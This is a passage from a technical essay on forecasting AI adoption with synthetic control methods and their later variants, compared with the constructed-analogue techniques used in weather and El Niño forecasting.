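### Donors that AI affects, and investment ahead of use

The method assumes that the target has no effect on the donors, a condition economists call *no interference*. Abadie and colleagues dropped 11 states from the California study because they had introduced their own tobacco programmes or large tax increases. They also dropped the District of Columbia. They worried that anti-smoking feeling might have spread from California to the remaining states, which would make the programme's effect look too small. The German study has a similar weakness. If reunification diverted West German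 demand and investment from Austria, synthetic West Germany grew too slowly and the estimated cost of reunification is too low.

These examples show a conflict that Abadie describes between two requirements for donors. The donors most similar to the target tend to share its shocks, but they are also the ones the target is most likely to affect. The obvious donors for AI are electricity, the internet, computers and smartphones, and AI runs on all of them. Its data centres add to electricity demand, and people who ask a chatbot a question may visit fewer websites.

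Aligning donors by age removes much of this problem, because AI can't have affected electricity in 1890 or the internet in 2004. A ten-year forecast uses only the donors' first ten years, which for these technologies ended before ChatGPT existed. The problem returns when a long forecast uses young donors. iPhone-style smartphones date from 2007, so all their figures after age 15 come from after ChatGPT's release. Comparing AI with the current growth of electricity or web traffic raises the problem immediately. Statistical screening offers little help with a pool of only ten technologies. *Spillover Detection for Donor Selection in Synthetic Control Models* (2024) tests procedures for finding unaffected donors on simulated pools of 1,000, of which 80% are contaminated.

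The donors' influence on AI is harder to remove than AI's influence on the donors, because AI spread over networks and devices that were already in place from the donors. Some donors also depended on others, as the early consumer internet did on home computers and telephone lines. The proof of the bound assumes that shocks are independent across units, so three donors that rose together provide less information than three unrelated ones.

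A synthetic control can mislead when people act before the event under study, as smokers might by stocking up before a state tax rise. A policy study can avoid this by ending the matching window before anyone could have reacted. A forecast of AI has no single event to anticipate, but companies build data centres for demand they expect years later, as railway and fibre-optic companies built ahead of their traffic. Investment figures for AI's first four years therefore reflect investors' beliefs about its later years. If today's investors have watched the internet grow and commit money sooner than the internet's investors did, a composite fitted to investment would put AI further along its curve than its use justifies. Matching on use avoids most of this problem, although investors can also raise early use by subsidising cheap or free access.

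### Backdating

Researchers can test a composite by *backdating*, or pretending that the matching window ended earlier than it did. Abadie backdated German reunification from 1990 to 1980 and fitted the weights without any later data. The new composite followed West German output closely through the 1980s, which shows that it could predict a decade that was not used to fit it. A gap still opened around 1990, though it was somewhat smaller than in the original study. Because the gap reappeared, it is less likely to be a product of the fitting.

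For AI, a forecaster could fit the weights to the first two years and predict the third and fourth. Failing this test would be informative, but passing it would show little about the next decade. In the invented example, a composite that levels off at 30% would be less than two percentage points off at age four even if the true ceiling were 90%.

### Choosing a model by its fit

When several composites are possible, many researchers choose the one with the closest fit. Pickett and colleagues tested this practice on simulated data, where they knew the right answer. They based the simulations on Alaska around 1982, when the state began paying residents a yearly dividend, and used the share of people working part-time as the outcome. They created eight scenarios, with 1,000 datasets each, by varying how closely Alaska resembled the other states and how they generated the outcome. The main simulations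 had 50 years of history before the dividend.

Pickett and colleagues then ranked nine versions of four related methods by closeness of fit and by bias. The version with the closest fit was most often the least biased, but the third most common result was that it was the most biased. For the standard synthetic control, closer fit went with lower bias in one scenario they highlight, with a rank correlation of 0.45. For several other methods, the correlation was near zero or negative. The standard method's modest correlation weakened when they repeated the exercise with 20 and 5 years of history. They conclude that a poor fit is a good reason to distrust a composite, but a close fit isn't enough to trust one.

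Pickett and colleagues also examined whether researchers can leave out measured attributes (covariates) and match on the outcome alone. In theory, a long and exact match on the outcome makes the attributes unnecessary. Abadie objects that any attribute left out of $Z$ becomes part of $\mu$, which increases the number of unmeasured factors and so raises the bound on the bias. In the simulations of the standard method, including the attributes improved the fit 64% of the time, and in those cases it also substantially reduced the bias. In the other 36%, leaving them out gave a closer fit but only slightly less bias. Pickett and colleagues therefore advise including attributes that are relevant to the outcome, even when they worsen the fit.

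That advice suits AI, because its price, infrastructure needs and ease of use may be more informative than four points on a curve. But including attributes helped only slightly in the five-year simulations, even though in theory they should help most when the history is short. The simulations also left out nonlinear processes and processes that change over time. S-shaped adoption is nonlinear, so the results may be too favourable to composites of technologies.

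Choosing donors only by statistical fit also lets a researcher cherry-pick them to get a preferred answer, as *Dynamical systems theory for causal inference with application to synthetic control methods* (2018) warns. Abadie's safeguard is to publish the weights before the outcomes exist, which a forecaster can always do. For a composite of technologies, the published plan would have to fix the launch dates as well as the donors, since moving a donor's launch by two years changes which of its years the procedure compares with AI's first four.

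## What do the later versions of the method correct?

A researcher who fixes the donors and launch dates in advance can still get a bad composite. Its weights may fall on donors that look nothing like the target, or no permitted blend may come close to the target. Econometricians have developed a separate modification for each of these problems and for several others. Most keep the positive donor weights and add a penalty, a correction or a transformation of the data.

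An invented example from earlier helps compare these versions. It used a composite of 0.6 internet and 0.4 personal computer. At age ten, the internet had reached 50% of households and the personal computer 30%, so the composite forecast for AI at that age was 42%. Several of the newer versions produce a different forecast from the same two donors.

### Distant donors

In the standard method, a donor's own distance from the target costs nothing, which is how nuclear weapons came to make up a quarter of the invented AI composite. Such a blend can match the attributes and still miss the outcome. Alberto Abadie and Jérémy L'Hour's penalised estimator, published in 2021, charges for distance by minimising

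$$\Big\|x_1-\sum_j w_j x_j\Big\|^2+\lambda\sum_j w_j\,\|x_1-x_j\|^2$$

under the usual constraints on the weights. Here $x_1$ is the target's list of attributes, $x_j$ is donor $j$'s, and the double bars measure the distance between two lists. The first term is the standard one, the distance from the target to the blend. The second is the average distance from the target to the individual donors, and $\lambda$ is its price.

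A tiny $\lambda$ only breaks ties between equally good sets of weights. Liao, Shi and Zheng (2025) point out in *A Relaxation Approach to Synthetic Control* that a target inside the convex hull may have many such sets, particularly when donors outnumber periods, as they did in the California study, and that the penalty guarantees a single solution. In the invented example with four donors and AI at (6, 4), a tiny $\lambda$ picks an exact match made of 0.25 nuclear weapons, 0.125 personal computer and 0.625 internet, with no weight on electricity. At $\lambda$ = 0.1 those three shares become 0.20, 0.36 and 0.44, and the composite's state-control score falls from 4 to 3.6. When $\lambda$ is above about 0.56, the personal computer, AI's nearest neighbour, gets all the weight.

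The penalty helps only if units that are close on the chosen attributes also have close outcomes. Applying it to AI also requires at least one donor that is close to AI and some way of setting $\lambda$. If every past technology is far from AI, a large $\lambda$ merely selects the least distant one.

Kellogg and three colleagues reached a similar compromise in 2021 by averaging two sets of weights:

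$$w=\varphi\,w^{\text{match}}+(1-\varphi)\,w^{\text{sc}}$$

The first set comes from nearest-neighbour matching and the second from the standard synthetic control. Matching errs when even the nearest donor differs from the target, and the synthetic control errs when it averages donors that are too unlike each other. If the internet is AI's nearest neighbour and $\varphi$ is a quarter, the forecast for age ten is 0.25 × 50 + 0.75 × 42, or 44%. *Targeted Synthetic Control Method* (Wang, Frauen and colleagues, 2026) notes that such hybrids are still built from weights, so they stay within the donors' range.

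Cross-validation on the target's own history sets $\varphi$. AI has four years of history, so this might mean fitting to the first three and predicting the fourth, which is too early to show much difference between values of $\varphi$.

A third approach, *ClusterSC* (Rho, Tang and colleagues, 2025), sorts the donors into groups that behave alike, finds the group nearest the target, and fits weights to that group only. It is designed for data on individuals, such as patients or households, where donors far outnumber time periods and each extra donor adds noise. Ten technologies would split into groups of two or three, and a historian could sort them just as well by hand.

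Liao and colleagues instead spread the weights across more donors to reduce the damage that any single donor can do. They see no compelling reason in many economic settings why only a few donors should matter. Their method looks for the most even set of weights (the smallest $\sum_j w_j^2$) that still roughly satisfies the conditions for a good fit. When donors fall into groups, it gives the members of each group approximately equal weights. Applied to technologies, it might give home computers, the internet and smartphones similar weights if their early records resembled one another. That would make a forecast less sensitive to an unusual event in one technology's history, such as the dot-com crash, but would not correct for a feature that all three share and AI lacks.

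### A poor fit

Sometimes no permitted blend comes close, as with the fast-spreading AI at (9, 4). *The Augmented Synthetic Control Method* (2018), by Eli Ben-Michael, Avi Feller and Jesse Rothstein, keeps the imperfect blend and estimates how much its misses matter. The paper appeared in a journal in 2021. The researcher first fits an outcome model, $m$, that predicts a donor's outcome in year $T$ from its attributes and early history. The forecast is then

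$$\hat Y_{1T}=\sum_j w_jY_{jT}+\Big(m(x_1)-\sum_j w_j\,m(x_j)\Big)$$

The first sum is the ordinary composite. The bracket is the gap the model predicts between the target and the composite, given how they differ.

Suppose the model predicts household adoption at age ten of 44% for the internet, 33% for the personal computer and 52% for AI. The weighted prediction for the two donors is 39.6%, so the correction is 12.4 points and the forecast for AI rises from 42% to 54.4%. Neither donor had reached that level by age ten. The correction therefore removes the main safeguard of the standard method, because the forecast now depends on the model being right about a technology unlike those used to fit it. A linear model with six attributes has seven coefficients, and ten past technologies would be very little data for estimating them.

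Wang and colleagues tested the augmented method on simulated data, using neural networks as the outcome model. The standard synthetic control had a smaller average error in 23 of 24 cases, which covered four kinds of process, three forecast horizons, and both continuous and yes-or-no outcomes. Each average covers only five runs, and many of the differences are small relative to the variation between runs. The results still suggest that a flexible correction can add more error than it removes. Estimates for yes-or-no outcomes should lie between 0 and 1, but depending on the process, 3% to 27% of the augmented estimates were above 1 and 13% to 40% were below 0. A forecast of household adoption could exceed 100% in the same way.

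Their own remedy, the targeted method of February 2026, uses the outcome model to change the weights instead of adding a correction. Let $S_j=Y_{jT}-m(x_j)$ be the amount by which donor $j$ did better than the model predicted. The new weights are

$$w_j(\varepsilon)=\frac{w_j\,e^{\varepsilon S_j}}{\sum_i w_i\,e^{\varepsilon S_i}},\qquad\text{with }\varepsilon\text{ chosen so that}\quad\sum_j w_j(\varepsilon)\,S_j=0$$

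A positive $\varepsilon$ moves weight towards donors whose outcomes exceeded the model's predictions, and a negative $\varepsilon$ moves it away. The procedure stops when the surprises cancel out. The weights stay positive and sum to one, so the forecast stays within the donors' range. This method had the smallest error in all 24 simulated comparisons. But for continuous outcomes, it improved on the standard method by at most 7%, and often by less than 1%.

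The procedure has a weakness when the donor pool is small. In the invented example, the internet's outcome was 6 points above the model's prediction and the personal computer's was 3 points below. These surprises cancel only if the internet gets a weight of one third and the computer two thirds, which lowers the forecast to 36.7%. With two donors, the procedure reaches that answer whatever weights it starts from, so the result keeps nothing the researcher learned by matching the donors to AI. If both outcomes had been above the model's predictions, no value of $\varepsilon$ would have made the surprises cancel. A composite for AI could easily run into either problem, because standard weights are usually sparse and a donor that starts at zero stays there.

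Wang and colleagues also applied these methods to California's tobacco programme. Using the targeted method, they estimated a substantial fall in cigarette sales, in line with the standard estimate. They found the augmented method's path less plausible. Nobody knows how much Californians would have smoked without the programme, so this comparison can't establish which method was more accurate.

### Different levels

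A target may move in parallel with its donors while staying well above or below them. Standard synthetic controls treat that constant gap as a bad fit. The older difference-in-differences method allows for any constant gap but weights every donor equally, so it fails if the donors' average was on a different trend from the target.

Synthetic difference-in-differences combines the two. Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences*, present it as an estimator of policy effects. Rearranged as a forecast, it is

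$$\hat Y_{1T}=\sum_j w_jY_{jT}+\sum_{t\le T_0}\ell_t\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}\Big)$$

The second sum is a weighted average of the past gap between the target and the composite, with weight $\ell_t$ on year $t$. The forecast adds this average to the donors' later path. Difference-in-differences uses the same formula with equal weights on all donors and all past years. The standard synthetic control leaves out the second sum.

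The donor weights minimise the squared misses after allowing for a constant gap, plus a penalty on $\sum_j w_j^2$ that spreads the weights. The time weights give the average of past years that best predicts the donors' later outcomes, again up to a constant. For California, a tutorial also called *Synthetic Difference-in-Differences* gives time weights of 0.37, 0.21 and 0.43 for 1986, 1987 and 1988, and almost nothing for the 16 years before them.

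*Synthetic Difference in Differences* (Arkhangelsky, Athey and colleagues, 2018), the working paper behind the published article, compared the three methods on California. These results are from its November 2020 draft.

| Method | Average effect on sales, 1989–2000 (packs per person a year) | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Difference-in-differences | −27.4 | 16.4 |
| Standard synthetic control | −19.8 | 7.7 |
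| Synthetic difference-in-differences | −13.4 | 7.6 |

The published version uses a stronger penalty, nearly doubling its main setting for the California data, so its estimates are not identical to these.

The same 39 states and 31 years of data give effects that differ by a factor of two. Arkhangelsky and colleagues regard the largest estimate as suspect, because sales in California and average sales in the other states were clearly not moving in parallel before 1989. They also argue that when the other two methods disagree, the one they propose is often more credible. The estimates in the table are too close to test that claim, since the gap between those two is smaller than either standard error.

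Synthetic difference-in-differences can be used even if AI started ahead of its donors, because AI no longer has to lie inside their convex hull. *Synthetic Difference In Differences Estimation* (Clarke, Pailañir and colleagues, 2023) lists this as an advantage over standard synthetic control. However, the donors still have to reproduce AI's yearly growth. If AI gained more households each year than any donor did at the same age, no weighted average of the donors will run parallel to it.

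A constant gap is also a strange assumption for adoption, which can't exceed 100%. Suppose AI had reached 40% of households at age four and the composite had reached 20%. Adding those 20 points to the composite's 42% at age ten gives 62%, which is possible, but adding them when the composite reaches 90% gives 110%. Measuring the gap as a ratio of odds keeps the forecast below 100%. AI's odds at age four (40 to 60) are 2.67 times the composite's (20 to 80), and keeping that ratio gives 66% at age ten and 96% when the composite reaches 90%. This works only if everyone will eventually adopt, and whether they will is one of the things a forecaster wants to predict.

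Clarke and colleagues also require a figure for every period from each donor, which few records of old technologies provide, and at least two periods of data on the target before the forecast begins. Attributes play a smaller part than in the standard method. Before fitting any weights, the researcher uses regression to remove the influence of attributes that change over time, such as price, from the outcome. An attribute that never changes, such as whether a technology needs wires to every home, affects the result only through the outcome.

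### Different speeds

All these versions compare the target's fourth year with each donor's fourth year. If one technology does in two years what another did in six, their curves may have the same shape and still match badly. Cao and Chadefaux (2024) show in *Dynamic Synthetic Controls* how this produces false findings in policy studies. In their illustration, three series go through similar cycles at different rates. The standard method can't build the first from the other two, and it yields an apparent policy effect where there is none.

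Their solution begins with dynamic time warping, a technique that stretches and compresses one series to line it up with another. It pairs the years of the two series so that the total squared difference is as small as possible, without ever going backwards in time. A computer fills in a table of the lowest cost of aligning the target up to year $s$ with donor $j$ up to year $t$:

$$D(s,t)=(Y_{1s}-Y_{jt})^2+\min\{D(s-1,t),\;D(s,t-1),\;D(s-1,t-1)\}$$

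The three options in the bracket are to advance only the target, only the donor, or both. Tracing the path with the lowest total distance back through the table shows where the donor moved slower or faster than the target.

The later years need a second step because the target's path in them is unknown. *DTWSC*, from the documentation for the mlsynth software package, explains that the program compares each stretch of the donor's later record with stretches of its earlier record and uses the speed of the earlier stretch with the most similar shape. It then fits ordinary donor weights to the warped series. In a policy study, this order preserves the effect being studied, because outcomes from after the policy can't be used to set their own speed.

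This version may suit AI because technologies spread at different speeds, but speeding up a donor's record also uses it up faster. Suppose AI's adoption doubled every year and the personal computer's every two years, from the same starting level. Running the computer's record at double speed makes the two curves identical, so the forecast for AI at age ten is the computer's level at age 20. A smartphone record that starts in 2007 has 19 years in it, so at double speed it would run out just before AI reached age ten.

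Almost any early adoption curve can be stretched in time to match any other. If two curves both rise steadily from 1% to 20%, some stretching will make them coincide, whatever caused the growth. When every donor fits perfectly, the fit can't be used to decide how much weight each one gets. Researchers can limit the stretching, but then the weights depend largely on the limit they choose.

The second step also has trouble with technologies. A donor's first four years contain only growth, and its later record contains the slowdown. According to mlsynth, a later stretch with no earlier counterpart gets whatever speed the most similar-looking earlier stretch had. The method therefore has no evidence about the speed of the slowdown, which is the part of the curve a forecaster most wants to time correctly. Warping also leaves the other conditions in place, including that the target must lie in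 the convex hull of the warped donors.

### Trends that match by accident

In the factor model behind the standard method, the shocks peculiar to each unit are brief and independent, so a long matching window averages them out. Many economic series drift instead, because each year's shock permanently changes the level, and two series that drift independently can move together for decades. Liu and Xu (2026) stress in *The Harmonic Synthetic Control Method* that a longer window doesn't fix this, because the accidental correlation between such series doesn't shrink as the data accumulate.

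Matching yearly changes instead of levels removes the drift, but it also removes any drift that the target and the donors really share, which is often the best evidence for choosing the weights. The filter that Shi and colleagues used for business cycles has the same drawback. Liu and Xu add that the augmented method and synthetic difference-in-differences don't solve the problem, because both start with weights that accidental matches may already have distorted.

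Their harmonic method, published in May 2026, lets the data decide how much of the trend to match. It gives the target a smooth component of its own, $E_t$, and chooses this together with the donor weights. Leaving out a term that spreads the weights, the simplest version minimises

$$\frac{1}{\rho}\sum_t\Big(Y_{1t}-\sum_j w_jY_{jt}-E_t\Big)^2+\frac{1}{1-\rho}\sum_t\,(E_{t+1}-E_t)^2$$

The second term penalizes movement in $E$. When $\rho$ is close to 1, the penalty is so large that $E$ is nearly flat, and the donors' weighted path has to account for everything except a constant gap. When $\rho$ is close to 0, $E$ can absorb the slow movements, and the weights depend on year-to-year changes. The forecast adds the donors' weighted path to an extrapolation of $E$, which may repeat its last value or continue its recent trend.

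To set $\rho$, the researcher repeatedly cuts the history short, forecasts the next few periods, and keeps the value of $\rho$ that gives the smallest errors. Liu and Xu illustrate the result with two simulated datasets, each with 10 donors, 80 periods for matching and 20 for forecasting. The numbers are typical forecast errors.

| Method | All drift shared | Some drift separate |
|---|---|---|
| Match levels, allowing a constant gap | 2.2 | 15.3 |
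| Match yearly changes | 6.0 | 4.4 |
| Harmonic, repeating the last value of E | 2.6 | 4.3 |
| Harmonic, continuing the trend in E | 2.7 | 3.4 |

Each fixed choice does badly in one column, while the harmonic method comes close to or beats the better choice in both. These are single examples, but Liu and Xu also tested the method on real data. In their study of Hong Kong's output per person around its return to China in 1997, it forecast held-back years more accurately than the alternatives they tried.

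False matches are a serious danger for a composite of technologies, because donors aligned by age share no yearly shocks and any random drift in one donor's record is unrelated to drift in the others. But the harmonic method needs a long history to detect them. Four annual figures allow perhaps two trial forecasts, of the third year from the first two and of the fourth from the first three. If a low $\rho$ did best in those trials, much of the forecast would come from extrapolating AI's own trend, but past technologies are used because AI's record is too short to extrapolate.

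### The versions compared

| Version | Fault it addresses | Can the forecast leave the donors' range? | What it would need for AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalised | Weight on distant donors | No | At least one donor close to AI |
| Matching mixed with synthetic control | Averaging unlike donors | No | Enough history to set the mixture |
| Augmented | Poor fit | Yes, by the outcome model | Enough technologies to fit that model |
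| Targeted | Poorly estimated weights | No | Several weighted donors, some above the model's predictions and some below |
| Synthetic difference-in-differences | Constant gap in level | Yes, by the past gap | Donors that grew as fast as AI |
| Dynamic | Different speeds | Only by running a donor's record faster | Early evidence about the speed of later stages |
| Harmonic | Accidental matches between trends | Yes, by AI's own trend | A much longer history |

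None of these versions adds a missing donor to the pool. Suppose AI systems took over much of the work of improving AI, and their use and output accelerated in the second decade as a result. If no technology in the pool ever sped up its own development in that way, penalising, stretching or reweighting the donors' records won't produce the acceleration. Three of the versions could still forecast a path above every donor's, but the extra height would come from a regression, a fixed gap or a continued trend rather than from a past case.

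## What have weather and climate forecasters learned from composite analogues?

Weather forecasters had trouble finding past cases that matched the present decades before economists devised synthetic controls. Before computers could solve the equations of the atmosphere, forecasters often looked for a past weather map that resembled today's and predicted that the same weather would follow. Meteorologists call such a past state a *natural analogue*. In 1969 the meteorologist Edward Lorenz searched five years of twice-daily Northern Hemisphere maps for pairs that matched. He found no pair close enough to be useful, according to *Skillful Climate Forecasts of the Tropical Indo-Pacific Ocean Using Model-Analogs* (Ding, Newman and colleagues, 2018).

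Later decades of data did not solve the problem. According to van den Dool's *Empirical Methods in Short-Term Climate Prediction*, the closest match on record for an area as large as the Southern Hemisphere outside the tropics pairs a map from May 1977 with one from July 1999. Nearly every high and low on one map had a counterpart on the other, and their correlation was 0.81. But the height of the pressure surface shown on the maps typically differed by 72 metres, while measurement error was under 10 metres.

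### How long the archive must be

A past state is a good analogue only if it comes close to the present one in every important respect at once. Suppose the atmosphere has $N$ independent dimensions, and a random past state has probability $p$ of being close enough on any one of them. It is then close enough on all of them with probability $p^N$, so the number of past states needed to find one match, on average, is

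$$M\approx\left(\frac{1}{p}\right)^{N}$$

If a past state has a one in ten chance ($p$) of matching the current state on each dimension, finding a match takes 10 past states for one dimension, 1,000 for three, and 10³⁰ for 30.

Huug van den Dool, a forecaster at the US Climate Prediction Center, worked out this relation for real weather in a 1994 paper, *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?* He estimated that finding two Northern Hemisphere flows that match to within observational error would take an archive of about 10³⁰ years, compared with about 10¹⁰ years for the age of the universe.

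*The prediction of future from the past* (Cecconi, Cencini and colleagues, 2012) derives the same limit from Kac's lemma, which states that the average time a system takes to return to a region is inversely proportional to the share of time it spends there. The average wait for a match within a tolerance $\varepsilon$ therefore grows as $\varepsilon^{-D}$ in a system with $D$ effective dimensions. Chaos matters less than people tend to assume, because it limits how long a forecast from a good match stays accurate, and in a system with many dimensions the forecaster never finds a good match.

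Closer matches also bring diminishing returns. In a chaotic system, halving the initial mismatch extends the useful forecast by a fixed amount of time but requires an archive $2^D$ times as large, where $D$ is the number of dimensions. The archive must be 8 times as large with three dimensions and about a billion times as large with 30.

A system can have far fewer effective dimensions than variables. Cecconi and colleagues simulated a simple model of the atmosphere with 20 variables and again with 21. At the settings they chose, the 21-variable version had only 3.1 effective dimensions, compared with 6.6 for the 20-variable version. With ten million past states, they could find matches within one ten-thousandth of the system's range in the 21-variable version, but only within about a hundredth in the 20-variable version. Likewise, 15 attributes of technologies may have only a few effective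 dimensions if the attributes rise and fall together.

The formula can also be rearranged to show how close a match to expect from an archive of a given size. Each entry below is the share of past cases that must count as "close" on each dimension before one case is likely to be close on all of them, so lower percentages mean closer matches. The calculation assumes that the cases and the dimensions are independent.

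| Archive | 1 dimension | 3 dimensions | 6 dimensions | 30 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 technologies | 10% | 46% | 68% | 93% |
| 50 years of climate records | 2% | 27% | 52% | 88% |
| 4,000 years of simulated climate | 0.03% | 6% | 25% | 76% |

In the book's *Conclusion*, van den Dool judges that analogue methods with about 50 years of data can handle about three effective dimensions very well. By the same standard, ten technologies would support fewer than two dimensions. Forecasters are therefore unlikely to find a single past technology that closely resembles AI in cost, usefulness, infrastructure, regulation and speed of improvement.

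A forecast can fail even when the match involves only one series. *Why Past ENSO Cases Aren’t the Key to Predicting the Current Case* (2014), a post on the US government's climate website, looks for past years that resembled 2014 in the temperature of the east-central tropical Pacific, which warms every few years in an El Niño. In the six best matches since 1950, the following January's temperature ranged from 0.3°C below normal to 1.4°C above it, and three of the six led to an El Niño. This temperature spread was only somewhat narrower than the spread for years picked at random, and wider than the uncertainty in the best statistical and physical models of the time.

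### Constructing an analogue

Van den Dool's solution was to build a match by combining many past years. In a *constructed analogue*, every past year gets a weight, and the weighted combination reproduces the present state more closely than any single year does. van den Dool, in *Constructed Analogue Prediction of the East Central Tropical Pacific SST*, explains how he used one to forecast El Niño from data up to May 1997:

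1. Express sea temperatures around the world as *anomalies*, or departures from normal for the time of year.
2. Reduce each map to its five leading patterns, which are the shapes that account for the most variation. Five numbers then stand for the whole map.
3. Describe the present by the patterns in the last four three-month seasons, and describe each of 40 past years in the same way.
4. Use least squares to find the weights on the 40 years that best reproduce the present.
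5. Apply the same weights to the Pacific temperatures that followed in each of those years.

The fourth step minimises the same sum of squared misses as a synthetic control, but doesn't require the weights to be positive or sum to one. Of the 40 weights in the 1997 forecast, 20 were positive, 16 were negative and 4 rounded to zero. The largest in magnitude was −20 on the published scale, for the year ending in May 1973, and the largest positive weight was 14, for 1990. In the year to May 1973, a warm spell developed and then gave way to cold, so a negative weight on that year adds the opposite sequence, from cool to warm, to the composite.

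As with the nuclear weapons in the invented AI composite, a year's weight did not measure its similarity to the present. The years 1982 and 1990 tied for the highest similarity score, but 1982 got a weight of only 5. Van den Dool's explanation is that two years that resemble the present in the same way are redundant, so one may get most of the weight, with little left for the other to add.

The composite predicted that the Pacific would warm to about 1.1°C above normal near the end of 1997. The ocean was already about that warm when the forecaster wrote, and he warned that the prediction might be too low. The 1997–98 El Niño, one of the strongest of the century, peaked at more than 2°C above normal.

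A constructed analogue can have more weights than numbers to match, and then many sets of weights fit equally well. van den Dool, Huang and Fan (2003), in *Performance and analysis of the constructed analogue method*, choose among them with a ridge term, which amounts to minimising

$$\sum_h\Big(x_h-\sum_j w_jx_{hj}\Big)^2+\kappa\sum_j w_j^2$$

where $x_h$ is the present value of pattern $h$, $x_{hj}$ its value in past year $j$, and $\kappa$ a small positive number. The second term prevents large positive and negative weights that nearly cancel out, because such weights would magnify small errors in the data. Synthetic difference-in-differences uses the same kind of penalty.

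### Why negative weights work for weather

A negative weight on a past state makes sense only if the opposite state could also occur and would have the opposite consequences. Van den Dool found that this is nearly true of the atmosphere. He looked for *anti-analogues*, past states that resembled the present with the highs and lows reversed. When he reversed what happened next, the forecasts were only slightly worse than those from ordinary analogues.

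Technologies don't have this symmetry. If the average technology reaches 30% of households by age ten and an unusually successful one reaches 70%, the mirror image of the successful one would be 40 points below the average, at −10%, which is impossible. Measuring each technology against the average path therefore isn't enough to make negative weights safe, and the positive weights of standard synthetic control suit technologies better.

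Averaging past states, even with positive weights, also requires nearly *linear* dynamics. If change is proportional to a system's current state, the average of two states changes by the average of their changes. The equations of the atmosphere are not linear, because they contain products of variables, but van den Dool argues that seasonal forecasts behave as if they were nearly linear. He uses this to explain why expensive physical models took so long to beat simple statistics. In 2005 the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction gave some of its staff an award for a new climate model. According to the citation, numerical seasonal forecasts had matched empirical ones for the first time.

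According to van den Dool, the main advantage of a physical model is that it can calculate nonlinear effects, which require at least three interacting dimensions. He judged that seasonal models of the time had skill in only one or two dimensions, and he called the explanation a conjecture. Physical models for daily forecasting have skill in very many dimensions and have been much better than linear methods since about 1965.

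On a standard S-shaped adoption curve, growth is proportional to $x(1-x)$, where $x$ is the share of eventual users who have already adopted. This is close to linear in $x$ only at the beginning. If two donors have the same growth-rate constant but one is at 10% and the other at 50%, their average level is 30% and their average growth is proportional to (0.09 + 0.25)/2, or 0.17. A real technology at 30% with the same constant would grow in proportion to 0.21, so the composite grows about a fifth too slowly. The error is negligible when both donors are still at a few percent. Averaging is therefore less accurate in the later years that a forecaster needs to predict than in the early years for which AI's own data are available.

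### How much skill constructed analogues have

Van den Dool reports that constructed analogues did better than natural ones at *specification*, estimating one weather variable from another observed at the same time. He expected the advantage to carry over to forecasts, provided that the linear combination didn't distort the physics too much. He described constructed analogues as competitive with other statistical and physical methods for forecasting El Niño in the 1990s. Their forecasts were best for late autumn and winter and worse for summer.

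In the 2003 study, Van den Dool and colleagues built an analogue to soil moisture across the United States at the end of each month from 1981 to 2001 by weighting 66 other years. They first reduced each map of 102 locations to 30 patterns. The analogue for April 2000 matched the simplified map to within a few millimetres of water, even though no year had a weight larger than 0.20, positive or negative. To make forecasts, they applied the same weights to what followed each of those years. The scores below are correlations between forecast and observed anomalies, where 1 is perfect and 0 means no relation.

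| Outcome forecast one month ahead | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Soil moisture | Below 0.5 in autumn, close to 0.7 in spring |
| Evaporation | Just under 0.3 in winter, 0.65 in July and August |
| Temperature, three-month average | About 0.25 for most of the year, 0.10 in early autumn |
| Rainfall, three-month average | About 0.1 or slightly below |

A nearly perfect match on soil moisture gave good forecasts of soil moisture but forecasts of rain that the paper calls "next to useless". This is largely because soil stays wet or dry for months, while rain depends on winds that soil moisture barely affects. A composite matched on household adoption of AI could likewise forecast adoption fairly well but be of little use for forecasting productivity or employment, so each outcome needs its own test.

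The weights in this method depend only on the starting state, not on the outcome being forecast. Van den Dool and colleagues see this as protection against overfitting, because the procedure never fits the relationship between soil moisture and rain. But the forecasts can show large anomalies even where they have little skill, whereas ordinary regression would usually shrink them towards the average. A composite of technologies can likewise follow a dramatic path for 20 years after it has lost its predictive value, and a reader could not tell this from the path alone.

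### Searching simulated climates

Forecasters with a short observational record can also search for analogues in climate simulations, which can cover thousands of years. Ding and colleagues searched such simulations for *model-analogues*, simulated months that resemble the observed present. They used what happened next in the simulated ocean as the forecast, so they didn't have to run the model again.

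They used four models with control runs of between 700 and 4,000 years. For each starting month, they ranked simulated states from the same calendar month by distance:

$$d^2=\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\left(\frac{x_{ij}}{s_i^{x}}-\frac{y_{ij}}{s_i^{y}}\right)^2$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the observed anomaly of variable $i$ at location $j$, $y_{ij}$ is the simulated one, and each $s_i$ is the variable's typical variation in its own dataset. The two variables were sea surface temperature and sea surface height. The forecast was the plain average of 60 states, the 15 closest from each model. Giving closer states more weight did not notably improve the forecast.

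Ding and colleagues used model-analogues to make hindcasts for 1982 to 2015, up to 12 months ahead. The hindcasts were about as skilful as the forecasts that operational centres made by running the same four models forward from observed conditions, and more skilful in the eastern equatorial Pacific. The analogues were far from exact matches. When they were used to predict simulations from the same model, the average of the chosen states missed the target by at least a quarter of a standard deviation, even where the match was best. The forecasts worked because the analogues captured the large, slow patterns that determine the next few months, and the mismatches were mostly in small features that fade quickly.

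Matching on temperature alone made the forecasts substantially worse. Sea surface height reflects the heat stored below the surface, which later affects surface temperature. An AI forecaster would want a similar measure of something that drives later adoption, such as how many firms have reorganised their work around the technology, and would need it for every donor.

Acosta Navarro, Aranyossy and colleagues (2025), in *Seamless seasonal to multi-annual predictions of temperature and Standardized Precipitation Index*, searched a library of 149 simulations from 19 models, or 10,579 model years, and extended the forecasts to four years. At three months, the European weather centre's operational system generally predicted temperature better than the analogues, but over land the differences in error were mostly not statistically significant. The two were comparable for a measure of drought. At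 one and two years, the analogues were competitive with a conventional climate model. Part of the analogues' skill came from having a larger ensemble, with 149 members against the operational system's 25, and they lost skill when limited to 25.

The library of simulations used by Acosta Navarro and colleagues covers 1960 to 2030, so an analogue for a recent month could come from a decade with less greenhouse gas in the atmosphere. They correct for this by removing the long-term warming from the analogues' temperatures and adding back the warming expected for the forecast year. They estimate that warming from the average of all the simulations. Technology donors from different decades need the same kind of correction, but we can't estimate the effect of the date this way because we have only one history to observe.

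Researchers could simulate technologies too, but this part of the climate forecasters' success is hard to copy. Climate models rest on physical laws and draw on decades of daily observations. A simulated technology would follow its programmer's assumptions about final adoption and the speed of growth, which are the points in dispute. Searching even a million such simulations would mostly return those assumptions.

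### Learning which differences matter

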